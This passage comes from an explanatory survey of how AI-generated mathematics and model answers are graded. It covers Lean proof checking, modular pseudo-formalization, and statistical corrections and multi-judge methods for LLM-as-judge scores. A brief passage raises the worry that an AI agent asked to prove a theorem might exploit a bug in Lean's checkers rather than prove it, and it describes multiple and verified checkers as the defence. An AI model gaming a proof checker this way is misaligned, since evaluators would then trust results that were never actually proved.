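Sutherland (2026) logged many of these checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. One checker went through the whole exported proof in 28 minutes and another in just over three, each on a large computer. The log also shows that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. This matters because a file could otherwise assume the result it is supposed to prove by adding it as an axiom.

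The checkers are software and can have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes a spike in bugs discovered in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026, as AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI agent told to prove a theorem might exploit such a bug instead of proving it. Breitner had not seen an agent try this without being asked, but the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberately misleading ones.

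Using several checkers helps because they are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner also built a checker, con-leche, that comes with a formal proof that it never accepts a false theorem, assuming the usual foundations of set theory. It was among the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof.

A formal check has a specificity close to 1, but its sensitivity can be very low because it can only pass proofs written in Lean. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, reports that only about 45% of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with any Lean code. An evaluator cannot count the rest as wrong. Requiring every model to write its proofs in Lean would avoid this problem, but it would test a different skill from writing proofs for people.

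### What people still have to check

The kernel verifies that the code proves its formal statement, but a person has to check whether that statement means what the evaluator thinks it means.

Xena gives an example with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A natural way to write this in Lean uses the type of natural numbers, which includes zero. That statement compiles but is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

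This mistake would soon be noticed, since nobody could prove the statement. Mistakes that make a theorem easier to prove are more dangerous. If a typo required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, the theorem would be true only because no such n exists, and the kernel would accept a one-line proof.

The Lean code that accompanies a paper sometimes proves a different theorem from the one in the paper. In about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw that the paper came with checked Lean code could easily have assumed that it did.

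How much a person has to read varies widely. Mathlib's two-line statement of the Riemann hypothesis is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. Experts have reviewed the library that contains the supporting definitions.

A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, by contrast, needed more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. In October 2026 the company Axiom announced a formally checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The proof depends on about 5,600 lines of new definitions, and as of mid-November Xena had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof passes the checker, because an error in defining one of the groups would probably have made the theorem false.

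An evaluator can avoid most of this by writing the formal statement first and giving it to the model under test. The model supplies only the proof, and a comparison tool confirms that the model has not altered the statement. An expert has to read each statement only once, no matter how many models attempt it.

### Pseudo-formalization

Much research mathematics is still hard to formalize in Lean. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, keep the structure of a formal proof but write it in ordinary language. They split a proof into modules, each of which states its premises, its conclusion, the argument connecting them and the earlier results it uses. No result may depend on itself, even indirectly, which rules out circular arguments.

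The method has four steps. A language model first rewrites the proof as modules, with an optional check of the rewrite against the original. It then examines one module at a time, assuming that the results the module relies on are correct. Next it reviews the reported errors, discards trivial ones such as typos, and reaches a verdict. Finally, the evaluator repeats the process several times and rejects the proof if any run finds an error.

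For example, a solution to a 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problem proves early on that a certain set cannot contain both a number d and its negative −d. A later lemma treats this as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. That does not follow, because the set {1, −2} meets the first condition but not the second. The error is easy to miss in a long proof, but the model caught it when given only the earlier result and the lemma.

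Barkallah and colleagues compared the method with the same model reading the whole proof at once.

| Test | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 200 AI-written competition proofs | GPT-5.4 mini | Both methods found about 90% of the wrong steps in eight runs, but splitting the proof produced 28% fewer false alarms |
| 100 research papers with 109 errors that their authors later disclosed | GPT-5.4 mini | Splitting found more of the errors, but both methods missed roughly 40% after eight runs |
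| 16 AI-written research proofs with 24 errors identified by referees | GPT-5.5 | Splitting found 66% of the errors in one run, against 54%, with about the same share of false alarms |

The last test is the closest to grading a very capable model, because the problems came from mathematicians' own research and no frontier model could solve them when they were released, but it is very small. The difference between 66% and 54% is about three errors, and only three of the 16 proofs were correct, far too few to estimate how often the method rejects valid research proofs. For the research papers, some apparent false alarms may be real mistakes that the authors never disclosed.

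Barkallah and colleagues also found that rewriting the competition proofs helped even when the model graded them in a single pass, so some of the benefit comes from spelling out what each step assumes. The method has the judge examine every part, unlike debate, in which a second model argues over where the weak points are.

It does not guarantee correctness, because a language model still checks each module. The rewriting step is also a weak point, because if the model fills gaps in a proof as it rewrites, as Naik and colleagues' judges did when grading, the checker receives a better proof than the one it is supposed to grade. An evaluator can test for this by planting errors in correct proofs and counting how many remain after the rewrite.

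## Correcting the score with a small set of trusted labels

A judge makes errors even when it has a reference answer or a rubric. An evaluator can measure those errors on a labelled set and adjust the raw pass rate to account for them. The Rogan–Gladen correction estimates the true accuracy from the raw pass rate and the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Prediction-powered inference subtracts the judge's average score from the average true score on the labelled items, then adds the difference to the judge's average on the unlabelled items.

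### The Rogan–Gladen correction

The earlier equation for the raw pass rate was p = (1 − specificity) + J · θ. Solving it for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / J

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for language-model judges.

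Suppose a judge with sensitivity 0.85 and specificity 0.60 passes 80% of a model's answers. J is 0.45, so the corrected accuracy is 0.40/0.45, or 0.889. The table shows how this result changes if one of the measured error rates is slightly wrong.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.857 |
| 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.889 |
| 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.909 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.000 |
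| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.800 |

Changing specificity by 0.10 moves the corrected score by two or three points, while changing sensitivity by 0.05 moves it by 9 to 11. The correction multiplies a small error in specificity by (1 − θ)/J and a small error in sensitivity by θ/J, so at 89% accuracy an error in sensitivity matters eight times as much as an equal error in specificity. Fortunately, a good model gives plenty of correct answers from which to measure sensitivity.

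The formula can also return impossible values. This judge would pass only 85% of a perfect model's answers, so any pass rate above 85% gives a corrected accuracy above 100%. Evaluators usually report such a result as 100%, but it may mean that the measured sensitivity is too low for this model.

For grades with more than two levels, Lee and colleagues replace sensitivity and specificity with a table that shows, for each correct grade, how often the judge gives each possible grade. If the judge's errors depend on something visible, such as answer length, the researchers correct the scores for short and long answers separately and then average the results.

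### Prediction-powered inference

Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced *prediction-powered inference* (PPI) in 2023. It doesn't need sensitivity or specificity, only the judge's average error:

estimate = judge's average on the unlabelled items + (true average − judge's average) on the labelled items

Suppose experts label 200 randomly chosen answers and find 90% of them correct, while the judge passes 82% of the same answers. On 5,000 other, unlabelled answers from the same model, the judge passes 80%. The judge's pass rate was 8 points too low on the labelled answers, so the corrected estimate of the model's accuracy is 0.80 + 0.08 = 0.88.

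The method is unbiased however bad the judge is, because it measures the judge's bias and removes it. But measuring the bias adds noise, and a poor judge can add more noise than its verdicts are worth. In that case, the evaluator would have done better to ignore the judge and report the experts' 90%. The tuned version, PPI++, avoids this by choosing how much weight to give the judge:

estimate = true average on the labelled items + λ · (judge's average on the unlabelled items − judge's average on the labelled items)

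With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it is the experts' average alone. The variance of the estimate is a quadratic in λ, and its lowest point is at

λ = covariance of truth and verdict / ((1 + n/N) · variance of the verdict)

where n is the number of labelled items and N the number of unlabelled ones.

To calculate λ, the evaluator needs the full counts from the labelled set. Suppose they are as follows.

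| | Judge passed | Judge failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 156 | 24 | 180 |
| Wrong answers | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 164 | 36 | 200 |

The covariance is 156/200 − 0.90 × 0.82 = 0.042, and the variance of the verdict is 0.82 × 0.18 = 0.148. This makes λ about 0.27 and the estimate 0.90 + 0.27 × (0.80 − 0.82), or 0.895. The judge accepted a slightly smaller share of the unlabelled answers, which suggests that they were slightly worse, so the method lowers the experts' figure by half a percentage point.

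For pass/fail verdicts, the same result can be calculated more easily. Of the labelled answers that the judge passed, 95.1% were correct, and of those it failed, 66.7% were. The judge passed 4,164 of the full 5,200 answers and failed 1,036. Applying the two percentages to these totals gives about 4,652 correct answers, or 89.5%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this method matches optimally tuned PPI++ in large samples. The method also works for a judge that grades from 1 to 5, using the average true score for each grade. In the paper's simulations, this gave narrower intervals than PPI++ when the true scores did not rise linearly with the grades.

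### Forming intervals

The corrected score is uncertain because both the labelled set and the unlabelled set are samples. For PPI, the variance is the variance of the verdict divided by N, plus the variance of the judge's error divided by n. For the Rogan–Gladen correction it is

[p(1 − p)/N + (1 − θ)² · specificity(1 − specificity)/n₀ + θ² · sensitivity(1 − sensitivity)/n₁] / J²

where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of wrong and correct answers in the labelled set. The estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval. For small samples, Lee and colleagues add one right and one wrong verdict to the counts behind each error rate, and about two passes and two fails to the judge's totals.

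These are the results for the worked example, all from the same 200 labels and 5,000 extra verdicts.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' labels alone | 0.900 | 0.858 to 0.942 |
| PPI | 0.880 | 0.825 to 0.935 |
| PPI++ | 0.895 | 0.856 to 0.933 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.857 | 0.74 to 0.97 |

Ordinary PPI and Rogan–Gladen both do worse than using the trusted labels alone, while PPI++ does slightly better. Chen and colleagues prove that this order holds in general for large samples, with PPI++ the most precise, followed by PPI and then Rogan–Gladen, and that the three tie only if the judge is perfect.

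These symmetric intervals can extend below 0% or above 100% when the estimate is close to either limit. Chen and colleagues avoid this by calculating the interval for the logarithm of the odds, θ/(1 − θ), and converting it back. For PPI++ in the example, this gives 0.849 to 0.927. Fiedler instead uses the bootstrap, drawing thousands of random samples, with replacement, from the labelled and unlabelled sets separately and recalculating the estimate each time. The interval is the middle 95% of the results. When comparing two models on the same questions, the evaluator should resample whole questions so that both models' answers to a question stay together.

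Chen and colleagues tested the methods on users' votes between Claude Opus 4 and three rival models, using about 10% of the votes as labels. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, and the J of their verdicts ranged from 0.14 to 0.46. The 90% intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide for PPI++, 0.35 to 0.44 for PPI, and 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan–Gladen, which is too wide to be useful for a win rate, which must lie between 0 and 1. The 41 to 49 labels alone would have given intervals about 0.23 to 0.26 wide by the textbook formula, so the judges' verdicts seem to have added nothing, even with the best method.

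Lee and colleagues work out when the Rogan–Gladen correction gives a better estimate than the trusted labels alone, assuming unlimited judge verdicts. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 0.854 for the correction to help at all. When both are 0.90, it helps only for models with a true accuracy between 17% and 83%. For a model with 95% accuracy, both must be about 0.96. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, which records people's votes between models' answers, and none was accurate enough for the correction to help with any model, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

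They also show how to make Rogan–Gladen more precise by choosing how many wrong answers (n₀) and correct answers (n₁) to include in the labelled set. Their rule is n₀ ≈ (1/p − 1) · √κ · n₁, where κ is the judge's error rate on wrong answers divided by its error rate on correct ones. For the judge with sensitivity 0.85 and specificity 0.60, the rule gives 58 wrong answers in a set of 200. But the rule assumes a judge with few errors, and minimising the variance formula directly gives about 29, close to the roughly 22 in a random sample. An equal split would be much worse, because most of the uncertainty comes from sensitivity. Oversampling wrong answers still helps to measure specificity, but it does little to improve this estimate of a good model's accuracy.

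### Why a judge can at most halve the labelling

Dorner and colleagues proved that no unbiased method can more than double the effective number of trusted labels if the judge's agreement rate with those labels is at least 50% but no higher than the model's accuracy. This holds however many verdicts the judge supplies. Their proof maximises a formula case by case, but a shorter argument also works.

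1. Let ρ be the correlation between truth and verdict. With unlimited verdicts, the variance of PPI++ is 1 − ρ² times the variance from labels alone, so n labels are worth n/(1 − ρ²). Dorner and colleagues show that no unbiased method using the same data can do better.

2. The quantity 1 − ρ² is the share of the uncertainty about an answer that remains once the verdict is known. If an answer has a chance R of being correct, its variance is R(1 − R). In the labelled set above, R is 0.951 for passes and 0.667 for fails, and the average variance is 0.078. Without the verdict, it was 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.090. The verdict therefore leaves 87% of the uncertainty in place.

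3. Now suppose someone has to guess whether each answer is correct. Guessing "correct" every time is wrong on a share 1 − θ of the answers. Following the judge is wrong on a share of one minus the agreement rate, which is at least as large. Guessing "wrong" every time, or doing the opposite of what the judge says, is no better. So even with the verdicts, the lowest possible error rate is 1 − θ.

4. For each verdict, the error rate of the best guess is the smaller of R and 1 − R. The larger of the two is at least one half, so R(1 − R) is at least half the smaller one. Averaged over all answers, the remaining variance is therefore at least (1 − θ)/2. The original variance was θ(1 − θ), so at least 1/(2θ) of it remains, and the labels are worth at most 2θ times their number. This is always less than two.

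A judge can reach this limit only if it fails every wrong answer. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and the judge fails all 100 wrong answers and 100 of the correct ones. Every answer it passes is correct, but only half of those it fails are wrong. The judge agrees with the true labels 90% of the time, which equals the model's accuracy, and 200 trusted labels combined with its verdicts would give as precise an estimate as 360 trusted labels alone.

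More typical judges save far less. The correlation comes from

ρ² = θ(1 − θ) · J² / (p(1 − p))

For a model with 90% accuracy and a judge with sensitivity 0.85 and specificity 0.60, p is 0.805 and ρ² is about 0.116. With 200 trusted labels, the effective sample size is at most 200 / (1 − 0.116), or about 226, so even an unlimited supply of verdicts improves the estimate only as much as 26 more labels would.

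The saving is even smaller if the model correctly answers every question the judge would, an overlap that can also reverse a ranking. Dorner and colleagues show that in this case, if the judge is more than 50% accurate on yes/no questions, adding its scores to the trusted labels improves precision by no more than having 1.125 times as many labels would. With the 80% accurate judge and 90% accurate model described earlier, 200 labels would be equivalent to about 202.

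### What happened on real benchmarks

Dorner and colleagues measured these savings on benchmarks and models that are now old. On the MMLU exam, the judge's verdicts less than doubled the value of the labels, except when the leading models of 2024 judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. GPT-4 did not double their value even when it judged the weaker Llama 3 70B, although the theorem would have allowed it to. On MT-Bench, a set of chat tasks, GPT-4's verdicts nearly doubled the value of the labels for some models but never fully did. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the value less than doubled even when the strongest model judged the weakest.

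Letting the judge give a probability instead of a pass or fail helped a little. Dorner and colleagues prove that PPI++ has the same limit in this case, under a similar condition on the judge's accuracy. When Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5 on MMLU, adding its judgments to the trusted labels still helped less than doubling the number of those labels would have.

These results are weak evidence about current judges, but the theorem applies to any models, including newer judges, as long as its assumptions hold.

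### Ways around the limit

The simplest way to raise the limit is to use a judge that makes fewer errors than the model, which is possible when checking an answer is easier than producing it. If the judge's error rate is half the model's, the limit rises from two to four, and if it is a tenth, to 20. The table shows what 200 labels are worth with each of three judges, assuming unlimited verdicts. The second judge has the error rates of DeepSeek-V4-Flash when it graded olympiad proofs with a reference solution, and the third is hypothetical.

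| Judge | Model with 50% accuracy | Model with 80% accuracy | Model with 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 0.85, specificity 0.60 | 255 | 243 | 214 |
| Sensitivity 0.81, specificity 0.90 | 414 | 318 | 233 |
| Sensitivity 0.99, specificity 0.99 | 5,051 | 3,304 | 1,122 |

Each judge saves fewer labels as the model improves, even though the judge's error rates stay the same. The judge with the reference solution more than doubles the value of the labels for a mediocre model, but adds the equivalent of only 33 labels for a very good one. So a reference solution helps the judge but doesn't necessarily make its verdicts a good substitute for labels.

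The theorem also assumes that the evaluator chooses the labelled items uniformly at random. An evaluator can instead divide the items into groups, such as subjects, and correct each group separately, since a judge that is worse than the model overall may be better in some groups. Dorner and colleagues tried this on the 57 subjects of MMLU. When GPT-4 judged two stronger models, it less than doubled the effective number of labels in every subject. When the stronger models judged GPT-4, one more than doubled it in six subjects and the other in one subject. Labelling more of the items that look uncertain may help more than grouping, though grouping can also make the estimate more precise without any judge.

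A third way is to use information from outside the data, such as what is already known about the judge's error rates. This can greatly reduce the number of labels needed if the information is right. Some methods assume that several judges make independent errors, and use that assumption to estimate the error rates without any labels.

### When labels for one model can serve another

An evaluator who replaces the judge can reuse the existing labels. The new judge grades the labelled answers, and the evaluator measures its errors as before. Replacing the model under test is harder, because the labels are for answers the new model didn't write.

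Lee and colleagues show that Rogan–Gladen stays valid if the share of correct answers changes but the judge's sensitivity and specificity do not, whereas PPI becomes biased. Suppose the labelled answers come from an old model with 70% accuracy, and a new model has 90%. The judge has sensitivity 0.85 and specificity 0.60 on both, so it passes 71.5% of the old model's answers and 80.5% of the new one's. Rogan–Gladen gives the new model the correct 90%. PPI subtracts the judge's average error on the old model, 1.5 points, and gives 79%. PPI++ gives 74%, because it starts from the old model's accuracy.

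The catch is that the judge's error rates often do change between models. Fiedler derives the bias that results from correcting model A's score with error rates measured on model B:

bias = [θ_A · (sensitivity_A − sensitivity_B) − (1 − θ_A) · (specificity_A − specificity_B)] / J_B

If the judge's sensitivity on the new model is really 0.80 instead of 0.85, the corrected score is 80% instead of 90%. The five-point difference in sensitivity becomes a ten-point difference in the score because the correction divides by J. Switching to PPI++ does not solve this, because Fiedler shows that a version adapted to use another model's labels reduces to Rogan–Gladen.

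Fiedler recommends measuring J on both models and checking whether the difference could be zero before sharing a correction. A difference in J is a useful warning sign, but the judge can have the same J on two models and very different error rates. If the judge had sensitivity 0.95 and specificity 0.50 on the new model, J would still be 0.45, yet the borrowed correction would give an accuracy of 112%. Comparing sensitivity and specificity separately is safer. Either check requires labels for both models, so sharing a correction saves little labeling the first time. It saves more later if the judge's error rates turn out to be stable across a family of similar models.

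### How a shared correction went wrong

In Fiedler's simulations, one model was truly 5 points more accurate than the other. When J was 0.3 for the first model and 0.6 for the second, a shared Rogan–Gladen correction was further from the truth than the raw scores, and its intervals contained the truth less often. PPI++ with trusted labels on each model's outputs stayed close to the intended 95% coverage throughout.

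The result was worse on real data. In the biology test described earlier, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judges' raw scores for Gemma 3 were well below those for Qwen 2.5. Fiedler then corrected the scores in several ways, using a third of the questions as the labelled set. The table gives the results with Mistral Large as the judge.

| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma 3 (points) | 95% interval |
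|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rates | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's labels for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, each model's own labels | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, each model's own labels | +14.2 | +9.0 to +19.5 |

The shared correction missed the true gap by 37.8 points, more than twice the raw scores' error of 17.5. It divides the difference in pass rates by J, which was 0.38 for Qwen. This can widen a gap but never reverse it, so the correction cannot fix a comparison that the judge got backwards. The interval also makes the wrong conclusion look certain.

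PPI++ ranked the two models correctly but overstated Gemma's lead, and its interval excludes the true value. The labelled sample seems to be the reason. The published error rates are consistent with a labelled set of 239 questions, of which Gemma answered 193 correctly and Qwen 163, a gap of 12.6 points. Because J was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers, the judge could do little to correct an unlucky sample, so the PPI++ estimate stayed close to that 12.6-point gap.

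Sharing the correction also failed in a case with no clear warning. On mathematics questions, Gemma was only 0.3 points ahead of the other model. The difference in J between them could have been due to chance, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval from −15.6 to −3.0. PPI++ with each model's own labels put Gemma 0.7 points behind, and its interval included the true difference.

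The law questions show how much a correction can improve the estimate of a single model's score. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.14 and passed 72% of Gemma's answers, although only 33% were correct. Rogan–Gladen with Gemma's own labels estimated Gemma's accuracy at 2%, while PPI++ estimated it at 37%, with an interval from 32% to 42%. PPI++ was accurate mainly because it gave little weight to the judge, which was nearly useless here.

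### Putting bounds on the judge's errors

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* proposes *constrained maximum likelihood*, which limits how bad or good the judge can be. It starts from the fact that a labelled answer falls into one of four groups:

- correct and passed, with probability θ · sensitivity
- correct and failed, with probability θ · (1 − sensitivity)
- wrong and passed, with probability (1 − θ)(1 − specificity)
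- wrong and failed, with probability (1 − θ) · specificity

An unlabelled answer passes with probability p, which depends on the same three unknowns. The method finds the values of θ, sensitivity and specificity that make all the observed counts most probable. Without bounds on the error rates, it is as precise as PPI++ in large samples and gives 0.895 in the worked example. The constrained version limits each error rate to a set range.

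Suppose the evaluator knew both error rates exactly. With a sensitivity of 0.85, a specificity of 0.60, a model with 90% accuracy and 5,000 unlabelled answers, 200 labels would be as informative as about 780. This gain is well above the factor of two because the known rates are extra information. But if the assumed sensitivity were 0.05 too high, the estimate would be about 7 points too low, with a standard error of 1 point. More verdicts from the judge would reduce the standard error without correcting the bias. For a good model, an error in the assumed sensitivity matters most, as it does with Rogan–Gladen.

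In practice nobody knows the true rates, so the method uses the labelled set to calculate bounds on them. These bounds are 75% credible intervals, which have a 75% chance of containing the true rate given the labels and no prior knowledge. In the worked example, they are roughly 0.83 to 0.89 for sensitivity and 0.47 to 0.71 for specificity. The unconstrained solution already lies inside both intervals, so the bounds don't change it. They matter when there are few labels and the search would otherwise produce implausible error rates.

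The paper reports that this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, like having 10% more labels, on two tasks: finding mistakes in a classifier of toxic comments and finding unsafe answers. Grouping the items by the judge's confidence and bounding the judge's error rates in each group reduced the error by more than 30% in the best case, like having over 40% more labels. The gains were largest when the fewest labels were available.

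These are useful gains, but the main experiments don't test models that are more capable than their judges. They tested Qwen2.5-0.5B and Alpaca-7B, with the much larger Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B as judges. The method also uses the same labels twice, once to set the bounds and once to fit the estimate, and the paper's theory doesn't cover this. An evaluator of a leading model would have to test the method on that model's answers before relying on it.

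### Choosing a method

- Calculate the accuracy from the trusted labels alone first, and report it beside any corrected score. If the correction doesn't narrow the interval, the judge has contributed nothing.
- Use PPI++ when the labels are a random sample of this model's answers to the questions being scored. If the experts oversampled some items, weight the labels before calculating anything.
- Use Rogan–Gladen when the labelled set has a different share of correct answers from the items being scored, and there is evidence that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on both. If J is low, expect a very wide interval.
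- To compare two models, have experts label both models' answers to the same questions and correct each model with its own labels. A borrowed correction is too risky when the models are close.
- Try constrained maximum likelihood when there are only a few dozen labels, and check whether the answer changes with the width of the bounds. Don't tighten the bounds by guesswork.
- Estimate ρ² from a small pilot before planning the full evaluation. Even unlimited verdicts add only ρ²/(1 − ρ²) times the number of labels, which is 11% when ρ² is 0.1. If the evaluation needs a much narrower interval than the labels can give, the money should go to experts.

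## Inferring the truth from several judges that disagree

The Rogan–Gladen correction and prediction-powered inference both need trusted labels. When several judges grade the same answers, an evaluator may not need any. Under the right conditions, the pattern of the judges' agreement is enough to estimate each judge's sensitivity and specificity, as well as the accuracy of the model under test. The hardest condition to meet is that the judges make their errors independently.

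### The Dawid–Skene model

The simplest way to combine judges is a majority vote. Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, point out that this treats all the judges as equally reliable and independent. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, dropped the first assumption and kept the second. They were interested in patient records, which contain errors that nobody can check against the true answer. Researchers have since applied their model to crowd workers and language-model judges. It has three parts:

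- Each item has a true label that nobody sees. Here the label is "correct" or "wrong", and a share θ of the answers is correct.
- Each judge has an error table, which gives the chance of each verdict for each true label. For pass/fail verdicts, the table consists of the judge's sensitivity and specificity.
- The judges' errors have *conditional independence*, which means that once the truth about an item is fixed, one judge's error says nothing about another's.

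Conditional independence lets the evaluator multiply the evidence from different judges. If the error tables are known, Bayes' rule gives the odds that an answer is correct:

odds = θ/(1 − θ) × the product, over all judges, of (chance of this verdict if correct ÷ chance of this verdict if wrong)

Suppose three judges have accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on both correct and incorrect answers, and the best judge passes an answer that the other two fail. If half of the model's answers are correct, the odds that this one is correct are 1 × 9 × 1/4 × 3/7, or 27 to 28. That is a 49% chance, so the best judge's vote almost balances the other two. If 90% of the model's answers are correct, the chance rises to 90%. A majority vote would fail the answer in both cases.

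### Expectation-maximization

In practice, the evaluator knows neither the error tables nor the true labels. Either would be easy to estimate from the other, so Dawid and Skene used an algorithm called *expectation-maximization* (EM), which alternates between the two estimates.

1. Start with a guess at each answer's probability of being correct, such as the share of judges that passed it.
2. Treat these probabilities as fractional labels and calculate θ and the error tables from them (the maximization step). For example, three answers with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 count as two correct answers and one wrong one. A judge that passes only the first and third gets a sensitivity of (0.9 + 0.3)/2 = 0.6 and a specificity of 0.2/1 = 0.2.
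3. Put the new tables into the odds formula and recalculate each answer's probability (the expectation step).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing. The final θ is the estimate of the model's accuracy.

Ibrahim and colleagues warn that the algorithm may settle on a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall, although Dawid and Skene describe it as "slow but sure". The result can therefore depend on the starting guess, so it is worth trying several and keeping the solution that makes the observed verdicts most probable.

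### How agreement reveals accuracy

The simpler *one-coin* version of the model, in which each judge is equally accurate on correct and wrong answers, shows why this can work without labels. The judges with accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8 agree when both are right (0.72) or both are wrong (0.02), which is 74% of the time. The third judge, with an accuracy of 0.7, agrees with the first 66% of the time and with the second 62% of the time.

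Now suppose the evaluator knows only those three agreement rates. For each pair of judges, let c be twice the agreement rate minus one, which gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. For each judge, let d be twice the accuracy minus one. If the judges err independently, the c of each pair is the product of the two judges' values of d. The first judge's d therefore follows from the three pairs:

d₁² = c₁₂ · c₁₃ / c₂₃ = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

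This gives d₁ = 0.8 and an accuracy of 0.9. The same calculation for the other two judges returns 0.8 and 0.7.

The square root could also be −0.8. Judges with accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would agree exactly as often as these three, so agreement rates alone don't show whether a panel is usually right or usually wrong. The evaluator has to assume that the judges are mostly better than chance. *SkillAggregation* (2024) builds this assumption into its version of the algorithm by drawing each judge's starting accuracies from between 0.5 and 1.

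The full model also needs at least three judges. Three pass/fail judges can produce eight patterns of verdicts, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers. The model has seven unknowns, two for each judge plus θ. Two judges would give only three numbers for five unknowns. With three judges, no numbers are left over to test the independence assumption, whereas four judges give 15 numbers for nine unknowns.

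A strong model gives few wrong answers, which is a bigger problem here than with a labelled set because the algorithm also has to infer which answers are wrong.

### How shared errors mislead the model

Suppose two judges are 70% accurate and always err on the same items, while a third is 90% accurate and errs independently. The first two agree 100% of the time, and each agrees with the third 66% of the time. The formula then estimates that the first two are 100% accurate and the third is 66% accurate, because it treats the pair's verdicts as the truth and scores the most accurate judge by how often it agrees with them.

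This failure is especially likely when the model under test is more capable than most of its judges. If the judges learned from similar material, they may share a wrong belief and reject the same unusual but correct answers from the model. A judge that recognises those answers as correct then looks unreliable. The table shows 1,000 answers from a model with 95% accuracy.

| Answers | Number | Judges A and B | Judge C |
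|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary correct answers | 850 | Pass | Pass |
| Unusual correct answers | 100 | Fail | Pass |
| Wrong answers | 50 | Fail | Fail |

Judge C makes no mistakes, but the Dawid–Skene model estimates that A and B are perfect and that C has a specificity of only 33%, because C passed 100 of the 150 answers that the Dawid–Skene model classifies as wrong. It estimates the accuracy of the model under test at 85%. These estimates reproduce the observed verdict frequencies exactly, so checking their fit would not reveal the problem.

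Adding a judge D as good as C would show that something was wrong, because C and D would agree more often than the fitted model allows. But the judges would then form two pairs, with perfect agreement within each pair, and the verdicts alone could not show which pair was right. A few trusted labels on the answers where the pairs disagree would be enough to tell.

### How many independent judges a panel contains

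The *effective number of judges* is how many independent judges would carry as much information as the panel. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones, a formula from survey sampling gives

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The denominator is the factor by which correlation increases the variance of the judges' average error. As k grows, the effective number approaches 1/φ, so if φ stays at 0.4, no panel can be equivalent to more than 2.5 independent judges.

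In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured this for nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The models did language inference tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the three datasets had 1,000 items, and the trusted label for each was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli also simulated how accurate a majority vote would be if the same judges erred independently.

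| Dataset | Effective number | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | Best single judge | Majority vote if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 70.7% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 77.6% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 89.5% | 91.2% | 96.3% |

On MNLI, the average correlation between judges was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if the judges were independent. Using models from different developers did little to help, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456.

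When all nine judges gave the same verdict on an MNLI item, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% for the majority when at least one judge dissented. Unanimity is therefore useful evidence, but far weaker than it would be if the judges made errors independently. In that case, about 0.02% of unanimous verdicts would be wrong instead of 9.1%. Unanimous passes had a similar weakness in Grayzel's proof-grading study.

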